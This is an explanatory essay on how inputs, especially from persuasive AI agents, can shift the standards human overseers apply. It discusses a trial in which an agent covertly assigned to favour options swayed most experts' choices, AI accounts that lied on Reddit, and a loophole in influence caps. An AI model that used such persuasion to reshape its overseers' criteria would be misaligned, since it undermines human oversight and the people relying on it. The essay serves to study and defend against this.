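# Protocols that shield overseers' standards from value-altering inputs

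## How an input can change the standard a judge applies

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on people who approve or reject things. Raters score a model's answers during training, engineers accept or reject an AI agent's code, and a company's board decides whether a system is ready for release. An overseer, also called a judge or evaluator, is a person or panel whose verdict decides whether an output, a proposal or a claim goes through.

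The material overseers judge from often comes from the system under review or from someone with a stake in the result, and it may be false. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that research on people's reliance on AI has concentrated on cases where someone accepts a wrong recommendation or overrides a right one, which presupposes that a right answer exists. But an input can also change the verdict without changing any facts of the case, by changing what the overseer counts as good, or as good enough.

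### Belief and standard

Two things go into a verdict. One is what the overseer believes about the case, written *b*. The other is the standard, written θ: the criteria, weights and thresholds that turn those beliefs into a yes or a no. The verdict is a function of both:

v = V(b, θ)

In the simplest version the overseer scores the case on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and accepts if the total reaches a threshold *t*:

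accept if w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ ≥ t

Here θ consists of the criteria, their meanings, the weights *w* and the threshold *t*. Few people judge by calculating this sum, but it shows which parts of the standard an input can change.

Suppose a tenant wants a flat to be quiet and light. The tenant scores each quality from 0 to 10, gives quiet a weight of 0.6 and light a weight of 0.4, and rents only if the weighted total is at least 6. One flat scores 4 for quiet because it is on a busy road, and 8 for light because it has tall windows. Its total is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so the tenant turns it down.

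The letting agent mentions that the council will close the road to through traffic next month. The tenant raises the score for quiet to 6, the total becomes 6.8, and the answer is yes. Only *b* has changed, since the tenant still wants the same things. Suppose instead that the agent talks about how long the winters feel to someone who works from home. The scores stay at 4 for quiet and 8 for light, but the tenant now gives quiet a weight of 0.4 and light a weight of 0.6. The total is 6.4, and the answer is again yes. This time θ has changed. The talk about winters was a value-altering input, meaning one that changes an overseer's standard and not only their beliefs about the case.

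Many real inputs change both a judge's beliefs and the standard the judge applies. "The last tenant stopped noticing the traffic after a week" is evidence about how loud the flat will seem, but it may also lead a prospective tenant to care less about noise. If the prospective tenant makes both changes at once, the flat's total score rises by 1.6, from 5.6 to 7.2. The share of that gain due to the new standard depends on which change is counted first. If the change of belief is counted first, it accounts for 1.2 points and the change of standard for 0.4. If the change of standard is counted first, each accounts for 0.8. So even someone who knows every score and weight has no unique way to divide the gain, and an outsider who sees only that a no has become a yes knows far less.

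*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction in psychological terms. Cognitive states inform a person about what the world is like, and conative states about what it ought to be like. The paper also cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without some normative assumptions, nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour alone. Anyone who wants to protect θ therefore needs more than a record of verdicts, either the scores behind them or a comparison with judges who did not receive the input.

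A change in θ is not necessarily bad, because people often change their standards for good reasons. Which changes a protocol should block is a separate question.

### The routes by which a standard moves

The tenant's case shows the simplest route, in which an input changes the weights a judge gives to existing criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how much such weights change when nobody is trying to change them. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was repeated unannounced in the second round. The researchers scored every idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and then gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues estimated the weight of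 each dimension by regressing the overall mark on the eight scores, with extra terms to detect any change in weight between rounds, and found that the weights held steady.

A threshold can shift while the weights stay the same, as when an examiner marks more generously by the end of the pile. Zhang and colleagues looked for this too, using the repeated idea. Its overall mark rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be chance. They found firmer evidence that individual marks were noisy. The two marks that a researcher gave to the same idea agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement). An individual's mark had to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to count as a real change, so even a move from 4 to 8 could be noise.

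TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes experiments that may show a more dramatic shift in threshold. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released them in July 2026, with 3,132 participants. People answered hard questions and could always say that they did not know. Far fewer did so when they saw an AI suggestion that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. Payment for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only a little. The suggestion may have lowered people's threshold for committing to an answer. But the rise in confidence is equally consistent with an unchanged threshold, if the suggestion strengthened people's belief in a wrong answer enough to cross it. The experiments show a large change in verdicts but don't establish whether a change in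 threshold or in belief produced it.

An input can add a new criterion to a judge's standard by raising its weight from zero. For example, a hiring panel that has always looked at test results and references hears a candidate speak about mentoring juniors, and from then on it looks for mentoring in every candidate. Judges are especially susceptible to this in unfamiliar cases, because they may not have settled how much weight to give a criterion. Franklin and colleagues note that people often resolve new kinds of dilemmas inconsistently, depending on their surroundings and how someone presents the issue. In such cases, the input helps form the judge's initial standard.

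Redefining a term is harder to notice because the wording of the standard stays the same. Suppose a couple agree to rent only an "affordable" flat. If a broker persuades them to judge affordability by the rent without heating and service charges, flats they had rejected now pass, and they can truthfully say they never gave up their rule. In the formula, the weight and threshold stay the same, but the method for determining the score *b* changes.

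Trust in a source first affects *b*, because it governs how claims become beliefs, but it also carries over from one case to the next. An overseer who has found an assistant helpful nine times may ask for less proof the tenth time, which lowers the standard of evidence for everything the assistant sends. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes two findings that could reinforce each other. In studies of advice about personal conflicts, flattering AI raised users' preference for the assistant and made them less willing to take responsibility. In a separate study with two weeks of interaction data from 38 people, models often agreed with users more when they had information about them. A condensed user profile produced the largest increase for three of the five models, while one model showed no significant change. Liking an assistant is not the same as lowering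 one's guard, so the link to overseers' standards is an inference, though a plausible one.

The act of approving may also change a judge's standard. In the framework of Franklin and colleagues, preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour also often comes first and gives rise to new preferences. An engineer who has accepted a certain style of code for months may end up preferring it.

### A randomised trial with professional analysts

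The best measurement of this kind of shift in expert work is a trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on 27 October 2026 as *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*. The trial tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

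Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a paid advisory service. The fullest account of the task outside the paper is a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service, and the board wanted to know whether to subsidise and extend it or close it. The board set one test, that the service should raise farm productivity by roughly 3 to 4%, but did not define productivity.

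To produce an estimate, each analyst had to settle four things, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, with statistical adjustment | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
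| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |

Both options were defensible in every row, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The analysts then made a fifth decision, the recommendation.

A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts did not know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the assigned option as its own view, to raise it when the work reached that decision, and to make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions forbade the agent to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and allowed it to give way if the evidence went against the assigned option.

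On the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the lean had made no difference. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report a "flip rate" of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which is the share who chose an option when the agent favoured it minus the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The two figures express the same result: if the lean decides 72% of choices and the other 28% match it half the time by chance, total agreement is 72 + 14 = 86%. So the agent's randomly assigned lean decided roughly seven in ten choices, assuming hardly anyone went against it just to be contrary.

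In 38 instances, an analyst had already stated a preference when the agent made its case. Analysts switched about 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The sample is small, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). One analyst spent over forty minutes on the background material and wrote a detailed plan before opening the agent. The agent built the model and argued for a different choice on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single short line.

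For the measure of productivity, the standard clearly changed, not just beliefs about the farms. No fact about the farms can settle whether the board should care about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. A farm that harvests the same crop with half the fertiliser has improved on the second measure but not the first. By choosing between them, the analyst sets the criterion for judging the service, which is the redefinition route in a professional setting. Agreement with the agent was also highest on this choice, at 92%, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Weighting came next at 90%, and it too is a question about what matters, namely whether a gain on a large farm should count for more than the same gain on a small one.

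The method of comparison (82%) fits the definition less well. The less biased method depends largely on how the data arose, so an analyst who changed methods after hearing the agent's argument may simply have learnt something. Coverage (81%) falls in between. With about fifty analysts, a ten-point difference in agreement is about five people, so it is safer to conclude that standards changed about as easily as beliefs, not more easily.

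When the agent leaned towards extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way. In the main analysis the effect was 17 points with a one-sided p = 0.069, short of the usual cut-off, although TecnoAndroid notes that a simpler analysis without adjustment gave a one-sided p = 0.037. Herdağdelen and colleagues also checked whether the agent's lean led analysts to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, which would mean that they had stopped applying the board's threshold. The effect was 23 points, but with p = 0.110 it could be noise.

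So the agent's influence was weakest where somebody else had already written down the standard. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to protect overseers by fixing criteria early, but by then the analysts also had a number in front of them, which confounds the comparison. That number was no longer independent of the agent, and a firm threshold does little good if the definition of what is being measured is still unsettled. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations either to extend or to close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

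Afterwards the analysts explained their choices in writing, without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. In at least one answer, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent anywhere. The 52% who rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's had been influenced about as much as those who gave the agent more credit. Confidence didn't indicate the agent's influence either. Analysts who had followed every lean rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who had departed from at least one.

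Older evidence points the same way. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the importance the researchers in their study said they attached to each dimension did track the marks they gave. People seem to know fairly well which standard they are applying but have little idea where it came from. If so, asking overseers whether something has influenced them is a weak check.

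### What the trial leaves open

UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports two limits that Anthropic acknowledged. The trial covered one task, and the researchers had deliberately set the agents to back a particular option. An ordinary assistant may have no firm view on how to weight farms, or may lay out both options without recommending either. The effect in daily work could well be smaller, depending on the model, how clear the task is and how much the expert already cares about the answer.

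Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along", so it is unclear whether anyone's values changed at all. An analyst paid for a report on an invented cooperative has little reason to argue over yield per hectare, and may return to a favourite measure the next morning. In the verdict function, the θ that the analyst applied that day changed, but it is unknown whether the θ that the analyst would apply to the next case changed too. Giving the analysts a second data set without the agent would have helped to distinguish persuasion from compliance. The cooperative gets the same recommendation either way, but the difference matters a great deal for an overseer who judges hundreds of cases.

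The analysts may have done nothing wrong. Both options were sound, the arguments were honest, and, as TecnoAndroid observes, following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument is not in itself a surrender of intellectual autonomy. The concern for an institution is that all its analysts may consult the same model. If they do, the model's inclinations will settle the same open questions in the same direction, and the reports will look like many independent judgments.

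Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent, and they did worse. They took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those who used it, and 6 of the 11 made serious errors, against 3 of the 50 who used it. But Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports the researchers' warning that these 11 had less experience on average, so the gap cannot be attributed to the agent alone.

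### How persuasive AI is, in the laboratory and outside it

How much protection overseers need depends partly on how persuasive AI is in general, and the evidence on that is mixed. Laboratory evidence that AI is persuasive is strong. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes the conclusion of a June 2026 paper that frontier AI is a more capable conversational persuader than the best-prepared human experts its researchers could recruit. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reviews that work alongside earlier studies of weaker models. In one, conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, though the study had no human persuaders for comparison. Anthropic's own 2024 test found Claude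 3 roughly as persuasive as human writers, and a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found no significant difference between models and people.

Linch nevertheless guesses, with moderate uncertainty, that AI's skill at persuasion in the broad sense lies somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional, because its reach and visible effects seem much smaller than the experiments would suggest, with some notable exceptions. Linch gives this impression more weight than the experiments, which used contrived set-ups.

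Linch's own review, however, includes a case in which a laboratory test understated how persuasive GPT-4o could be. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments against posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it ranked around the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich covertly used GPT-4o on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th. The accounts in the Zurich study lied freely, and one posed as a victim of rape. The gap is presumably due in part to ethics boards, which restrict such deception in laboratory studies.

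The laboratory results seem the more relevant of the two for overseers. Much of what limits persuasion outside the laboratory is that people scroll past it and other voices compete for their attention. An overseer has to read the material, often alone and at length, much like a volunteer in an experiment. Small average effects can also matter more here than in an election, since one judge near the threshold may decide the case.

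But most of the experiments measured what people said they believed shortly after a conversation, and Linch notes that the earlier studies rarely looked at behaviour or long-run preferences. A drop in conspiracy belief is a change in *b*. It shows that a model can change someone's beliefs, but it is little evidence that a model can change the weights and thresholds of a trained reviewer who has to answer for the decision. The real-world impression is even weaker evidence, because nobody has been tracking overseers' standards in practice. The trial with the analysts comes closer to testing this than either, but it stops after one task.

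### Where five safeguards act

A source produces material that reaches the overseer through some channel and may change *b*, θ or both before the overseer gives a verdict. Protocols can intervene at different points in this sequence. Pre-registered criteria act on θ before the material arrives, because the overseer writes, dates and locks them without having seen what they will apply to. Keeping evaluators unexposed acts at intake, by assigning the verdict to someone who has never seen the suspect material. A frozen snapshot acts where θ and *b* combine, by replacing the evaluator's current preferences with a dated record or model of them. Bandwidth and format limits act on the channel, by capping how much the source can send or by requiring a form such as fixed fields, a single number or a neutral paraphrase. Comparison acts after the verdict, when exposed and unexposed judges have ruled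 on the same case and the gap between their verdicts is used to estimate the input's effect, much as the coin flips were used for the analysts.

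## Which changes of standard should be blocked

Blocking every input that changes overseers' standards would be the simplest way to protect them, but it would also block much of what makes an experienced judge better than a new one. For example, a building inspector who has seen a fire in an apartment block with one staircase gives escape routes more weight from then on, and few people would want to prevent that change.

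No protocol can prevent every change in overseers' standards. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people form much of what they prefer when they are asked, rather than recalling preferences they already hold. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures state the same fact. They also express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. So even asking overseers to write down their standard may change it.

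A safeguard has to block illegitimate changes of standard and let legitimate ones through. A change is legitimate if the way it came about gives the new standard authority. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of which ways do this, but none works in every case.

### Changes that nobody can assess in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that a protocol can't always let overseers decide beforehand which changes they would welcome, because for some changes they can't know. Paul (2019) imagines an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Only vampires know what being a vampire is like, so a human has to answer without the knowledge the answer depends on.

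In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, tasting durian for the first time is an epistemic transformation, because it teaches someone what durian is like and how much they value it, which no description could have told them. Having a child is also a personal transformation, because it changes what a person cares about. An experience is transformative in Paul's full sense if it transforms a person in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes political office among the possible cases, because people who hold it meet unfamiliar perspectives and have to represent them. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, extend the problem to groups, which also make plans without fully foreseeing how their values will change, and an oversight panel could be such a group.

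Many philosophers think Paul overstates how hard it is to judge an experience before having it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Harman argues that a person can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling, and Kind argues that the difficulty of imagining an unfamiliar experience is a matter of degree. In an example from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, it seems rational to look inside a mystery box because it has pleased everyone who looked, even though none of them can describe what they saw.

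The mystery box is less useful to an overseer, who needs to know whether the new standard is better. A record of satisfied users doesn't establish this, because those users now judge by the new standard. Harman's and Kind's replies apply better to overseers. An official who has never met a benefit claimant has probably met someone short of money, and can guess part of what meeting a claimant would teach.

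People bring about some changes in their values themselves. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes aspiration, in which a person works towards a value they don't yet fully have. Someone who is indifferent to music but suspects they are missing something might take classes, copy people who love it, and practise without knowing in advance what "right" would be. Callard calls their reason for doing this proleptic, meaning that they understand part of it now and can understand the rest only after they have changed.

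Callard uses this account to answer a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, the person has only worked out what they were committed to all along. If it doesn't follow, it came from chance or outside influence, and the person did not bring it about. Callard responds by giving authority to the later self, so that a beginner's efforts succeed or fail by a standard the beginner grasps only dimly. Callard compares this to sailors rebuilding their boat at sea, who can't step off it but may turn a rowboat into a warship plank by plank.

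A protocol can check for aspiration because working toward a new value leaves evidence. The analyst who planned for forty minutes and then adopted the agent's recommendation in one line did no such work. But effort doesn't guarantee a good result, since people also work hard to become loyal cult members. Callard's aspirants depend on teachers and mentors who already care about what the aspirants are learning to value, and a persuasive AI system could easily fill that role.

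### Four tests and two cases

Suppose both sides in a murder trial agree that the victim died of stab wounds and dispute only who held the knife. The prosecution shows a photograph of the body. The photograph has no bearing on the killer's identity, but after seeing it, a juror who would have convicted only if 95% sure is willing to convict at 80%.

An official has to decide whether to keep a rule that stops people's benefits when they miss an appointment. The official has read accurate figures on how many people lose income and for how long, and then meets some of them for the first time. The figures stay the same, but the official gives hardship more weight and decides to drop the rule.

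A real meeting would teach the official some new facts as well. Leave those aside, and the two cases have the same form: *b* stays put, θ moves, and a vivid encounter moved it. Yet most people would want to block the juror's change and allow the official's. These are the results that four tests of legitimacy give:

| Test | Juror | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self endorse the change? | Block | Block |
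| Does the later self endorse it? | Allow | Allow |
| Would the person accept it, knowing how it came about? | Block, if the juror can reflect clearly | Allow |
| Does it survive another presentation of the same reasons? | Block | Block |

### Endorsement by the earlier self

On the morning of the trial, the juror would have promised to convict only on strong evidence and would have been appalled at lowering the bar because of a photograph, so the test correctly blocks that change. But it would also block the official's change. The official's earlier self thought that the figures contained everything relevant and that meetings cloud judgment, and would have rejected the new weight just as firmly.

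The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story of Derek Parfit's that shows how strict this veto can be. A young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may be right about what money will do to him, but a young aristocrat who feared becoming a socialist could give the same instruction.

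Callard's argument explains why an earlier self's veto would block growth in particular. People can endorse only what they already value. They may notice that a new value would fit well with their others, but concluding that they ought to value something is different from coming to value it. So an earlier self can approve changes that follow from its present values, but it has no basis for approving a new value.

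The test improves if the earlier self judges the process of change rather than the result. Franklin and colleagues call people's views about how their preferences should form "preference-change preferences." An official who would have refused to give hardship more weight might still have agreed that officials should meet the people their rules affect. The revised test would therefore allow some growth, but it wouldn't help an official who already distrusts such meetings and may need them most.

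### Endorsement by the later self

Kanwal and Tran propose a version of this test, "reflective endorsement", as one of their constraints on AI systems. A system may influence a person only if the person would not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judging by the preferences they hold at the end of the period.

The official easily passes the endorsement test, and so does the juror, who may leave court feeling that only the photograph showed how serious the crime was. Anyone whose standard has been captured by an input will use the captured standard to judge the capture. Harry Frankfurt's willing addict, whom Callard mentions, approves of being addicted. Kanwal and Tran note that one could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single date. Waiting may help because shock fades, but the juror will have delivered the verdict by then.

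People can also come to endorse whichever path they take. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, examine the idea that a legal intervention is good if it makes people better off by their own lights. They find that this test may give no answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. An official who met the claimants may be glad to have done so, while another who stayed in the office may be equally glad to have kept a clear head.

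Researchers already use something close to this test on AI conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, includes instructions for telling distorted values from values a user developed legitimately. One sign of distortion is that a user later feels "talked into" a moral position, and another is that the user resents having left a moral judgment to the AI. Cases without explicit evidence that the AI caused the shift or the regret are to be marked "Unknown" or "No".

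That rule reduces false alarms, but every listed sign of distortion requires the user to voice some discomfort, so a user who is thoroughly and happily persuaded shows none of these signs. The requirement that users trace the change to the AI is just as hard to meet, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent afterwards.

### The history of the change

The philosopher John Christman looks at how a value came about. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. Their self-reflection must also have been uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

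Christman's later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* shifts the question from the process to the person's attitude to the result. Suppose a woman is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she no longer remembers. If learning this would make her disavow the cause, her devotion is not autonomous. But someone who thinks their upbringing was too strict can still be autonomous if they accept the person it made them. An official who went to the meeting under protest and resisted the change of heart throughout would fail Christman's original test but could pass the later one.

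This is the only one of the four tests that separates the two cases. A conscientious juror who is told that the photograph lowered their standard for conviction, but had no bearing on who committed the crime, will probably want to restore the earlier standard. The official, if told that the new weight came from meeting claimants, is likely to reply that this is a perfectly good way to arrive at one.

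The result then depends on the juror's state of mind while reflecting. A juror who is still horrified may conclude that the photograph was right to have that effect. To address this, Christman requires the reflection to be free of distorting factors, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. Without that condition there would be a regress, since someone could manipulate the reflection as well as the value. But with it, somebody has to decide which factors count as distorting. Anyone who counts horror as a distortion but not pity has already decided between the juror and the official. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* identifies the same problem in a related family of theories, which require reflection to be free of manipulation and "unacceptable" conditioning and must then spell out what those terms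 cover.

A further difficulty is how much discomfort should count. Christman uses "alienation" in a strong sense, to mean a wish to repudiate the trait and resist its effects. Quante (2012) argues in *Autonomous by default* that the condition is ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, the condition is too weak, because it rules out little short of a serious inner split. If milder unease also counts, it is too demanding for ordinary people, who live with plenty of inner conflict. A juror who feels a bit uneasy about the photograph but stands by the verdict would pass if only deep alienation counts.

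Anthropic's trial is a harder case than either of these. The analysts heard the agent's arguments openly, but did not know that a coin flip had decided which side the agent would argue. An analyst who learned this might disown their choice. Another might say that the argument was sound whichever way the coin had landed. Both replies are reasonable, but the first analyst's choice would fail Christman's condition and the second's would meet it.

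### Survival under another presentation

The last test requires no introspection. It presents judges with the same reasons in a different order, in neutral wording, or next to the opposing case, and checks whether they reach the same standard. If the standard depends on the presentation, the reasons alone don't account for it. Kanwal and Tran cite survey research in which the wording and order of questions systematically changed the answers, so there are many such effects for the test to detect.

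The juror's change of standard fails this test, because the bar returns to 95% when a sentence listing the wounds replaces the photograph. Most of the analysts' choices would presumably fail too, since an analyst who heard the agent argue for the other option would often have chosen it.

Unfortunately, the official fails the test in the same way. A neutral summary of the meeting would say how many people lost income and for how long, which the official had already read without being moved. If Paul is right about durian, no paraphrase could have moved the official as the meeting did. The test treats anything a neutral text can't convey as noise, but some of it may be insight. Franklin and colleagues point out that preferring calm, informed reflection is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people feel their true values show in the more emotional parts of their lives.

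One remedy is to keep the vivid input and balance it. The official could also meet people who gain from the rule, perhaps claimants who get seen sooner because others keep their appointments. If the official still gives hardship more weight after those meetings, the change has been tested more fairly. The same remedy would not work for the photograph, since a picture of the defendant's children would only add more irrelevant material. The cases differ mainly in relevance, because the official has to consider how much suffering the rule causes, whereas how terrible the wounds look doesn't help decide who made them.

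Relevance may be the best single guide to the two cases, and courts and agencies can often determine what is relevant from the question they have asked the judge. Relevance is a weaker guide when the question is open. The cooperative's board never defined productivity, so the analysts could not tell from their task whether the cost of fertiliser was relevant.

Surviving every presentation doesn't prove a change sound either. A mistaken argument can be persuasive in any order and in the flattest prose.

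### A cap on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran's "bounded influence" avoids some of these disputes by limiting the size of a change without first asking whether it is a good one. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have after dealing with an AI system to the preferences the same person would be expected to have under a baseline, meaning some reference course of events. The distance between the two at time *t* is

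Δ(t) = d(expected θ under the system, expected θ under the baseline)

where *d* is any suitable measure of distance. The system is admissible only if Δ never exceeds a fixed cap and its sum over the whole period stays within a budget *B*.

In the earlier example, the letting agent's talk of winters shifted 0.2 of the tenant's weight from quiet to light. If the baseline is a viewing without that talk, and distance is the sum of the absolute differences, then Δ = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A cap of 0.5 per viewing allows this change, but a total budget of 1.5 allows it for only three viewings (1.2), because a fourth would bring the total to 1.6. A lasting change counts against the budget every time the tenant judges a flat, even though the agent spoke only once.

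Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but their definition limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so a sudden jump to just below the cap would pass. The averaging creates a bigger loophole. Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. If an agent pushes each analyst towards one or the other at random, with equal probability, the expected preference is unchanged. Δ is then zero, although the agent may be deciding most of the choices. Measuring the distance separately for each direction of push would close this loophole, but the designer would have to anticipate the problem.

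The baseline is a bigger problem than the distance. Kanwal and Tran say that it may be minimal intervention in some settings, but that a human tutor might be a fairer comparison in education. For the juror, the obvious baseline is the same trial without the photograph, and the cap then works as intended. For the official, whoever picks the baseline in effect decides whether the meeting was legitimate. The change looks large compared with a baseline of no meeting, so the cap may block it, but it looks like no change if the baseline is that officials routinely meet the people their rules affect.

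Kanwal and Tran accept much of this. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's preferences already encode harm, as with discrimination or addiction, and they offer the framework as a sketch that leaves the baseline, the distance and the limits open. A cap is still useful for oversight because it bounds the damage that a persuasive source can do even when nobody can tell whether its arguments are good. But it also limits how much an overseer can learn from a source that is right.

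### The dispute over protection itself

Some people think standards that change too little are the greater danger. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, that humanity should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change in response to moral argument. The proposal is about the values of AI systems, but much of the reasoning also applies to human overseers.

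Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be suspicious if the present one were the first exception. If the ancient Egyptians had permanently fixed their values for everyone who came after them, the result would have been dreadful, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason to think better of fixing today's. This is the fear of lock-in, where a standard stays in force after its holders would have had good reason to change it. Bentham's Bulldog's main present-day example is the suffering of wild animals, which most decisions give no weight. He argues that people mostly haven't thought about this suffering, so the zero weight isn't a considered judgment. A protocol that shielded overseers from moral argument would keep the weight at zero.

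Bentham's Bulldog adds that values will drift a long way over time whatever anyone does, and that without deliberate reflection, the values that spread best will prevail. That may be true over centuries, but it matters little for a review panel that sits for a year, which can keep its standard for that long and revise it afterwards.

Bentham's Bulldog writes in the essay that handing over to an AI after "arbitrary reflection" could be disastrous. He argues that the AI's values should change only for good reasons, and that people should first make sure it is good at philosophy, for instance by surveying professional philosophers or building benchmarks. Once its philosophical ability is established, he proposes asking the AI itself whether its conclusions are true or merely ones it favours.

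Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, doubts that anyone yet knows how to establish it. In Forethought's podcast conversation *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai discusses whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Metaphilosophy means an account of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line, regardless of how eloquently it is presented. Moral philosophy has no such checker, so it can be very hard to tell whether an argument persuades because it is sound or because somebody optimised it to persuade.

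Dai's worry applies to the checks that Bentham's Bulldog suggests. Surveyed philosophers would themselves be overseers, and the AI's arguments might already have changed their idea of good philosophy. A benchmark needs an answer key, and nobody has one for the disputed questions. An AI could warn its user that an argument is one-sided and supply the opposing case, but bad counterarguments persuade people too.

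The two sides also seem to differ on how easily people's values change. Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to shrug if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animals' suffering mattered a great deal, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial gave way within an hour or so. Both could be true if people hold on to values that are part of their lives and give way on questions they had never considered, such as how to weight farms. Much of oversight consists of questions people had never considered.

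Dai's argument is stronger for now, because Bentham's Bulldog's case depends on a check that nobody has built. That doesn't justify cutting overseers off from moral argument. Until such a check exists, any protocol will block some growth and let through some capture, and which mistake is worse depends largely on whether the decision can be reversed. The agency can bring the rule back next year if the official turns out to have been carried away, but a company that publishes a model's weights because a captured reviewer approved it can't get them back.

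## Fixing the criteria before the material is seen

With pre-registered criteria, overseers apply the standard they set beforehand, even if their own has since changed. The juror, for example, could have written a note on the morning of the trial to convict only if at least 95% sure. The photograph might still have changed how the juror felt about letting a suspect go, but the juror could have checked the verdict against the note.

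Like any rule that lets people's earlier judgment override their later judgment, fixing the criteria in advance blocks good changes as well as bad ones. The official who met benefit claimants would have had to keep giving hardship the same weight as before, at least until the next review of the rule.

### From a blank sheet to a verdict

Imagine a hospital that wants software to draft prescriptions for doctors to sign. A panel has to choose between two proposals, A and B. Before opening either, the panel writes down its two criteria, safety and usefulness, each scored from 0 to 10. It weights safety at 0.7 and usefulness at 0.3, sets a pass mark of 7, and decides that the safer product wins a tie.

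The panel also has to define the scores. A 9 for safety might mean at most one dangerous dose in 1,000 test prescriptions, and a 6 might mean at most four. Without such definitions, a supplier can argue about what "safe" means without changing the weights, as Anthropic's agent did with productivity.

Next the panel tries the sheet on products the hospital bought or refused in earlier years. If the sheet would have passed a product the hospital later had to withdraw, the weights or the pass mark are probably wrong. Two members should also score the same old product separately. If one gives it 8 for usefulness and the other gives it 4, they are using the word differently, and the panel should find that out before meeting a salesperson. But past decisions also reflect past prejudices, so a panel that adjusts its sheet until it reproduces all of them will repeat the mistakes too.

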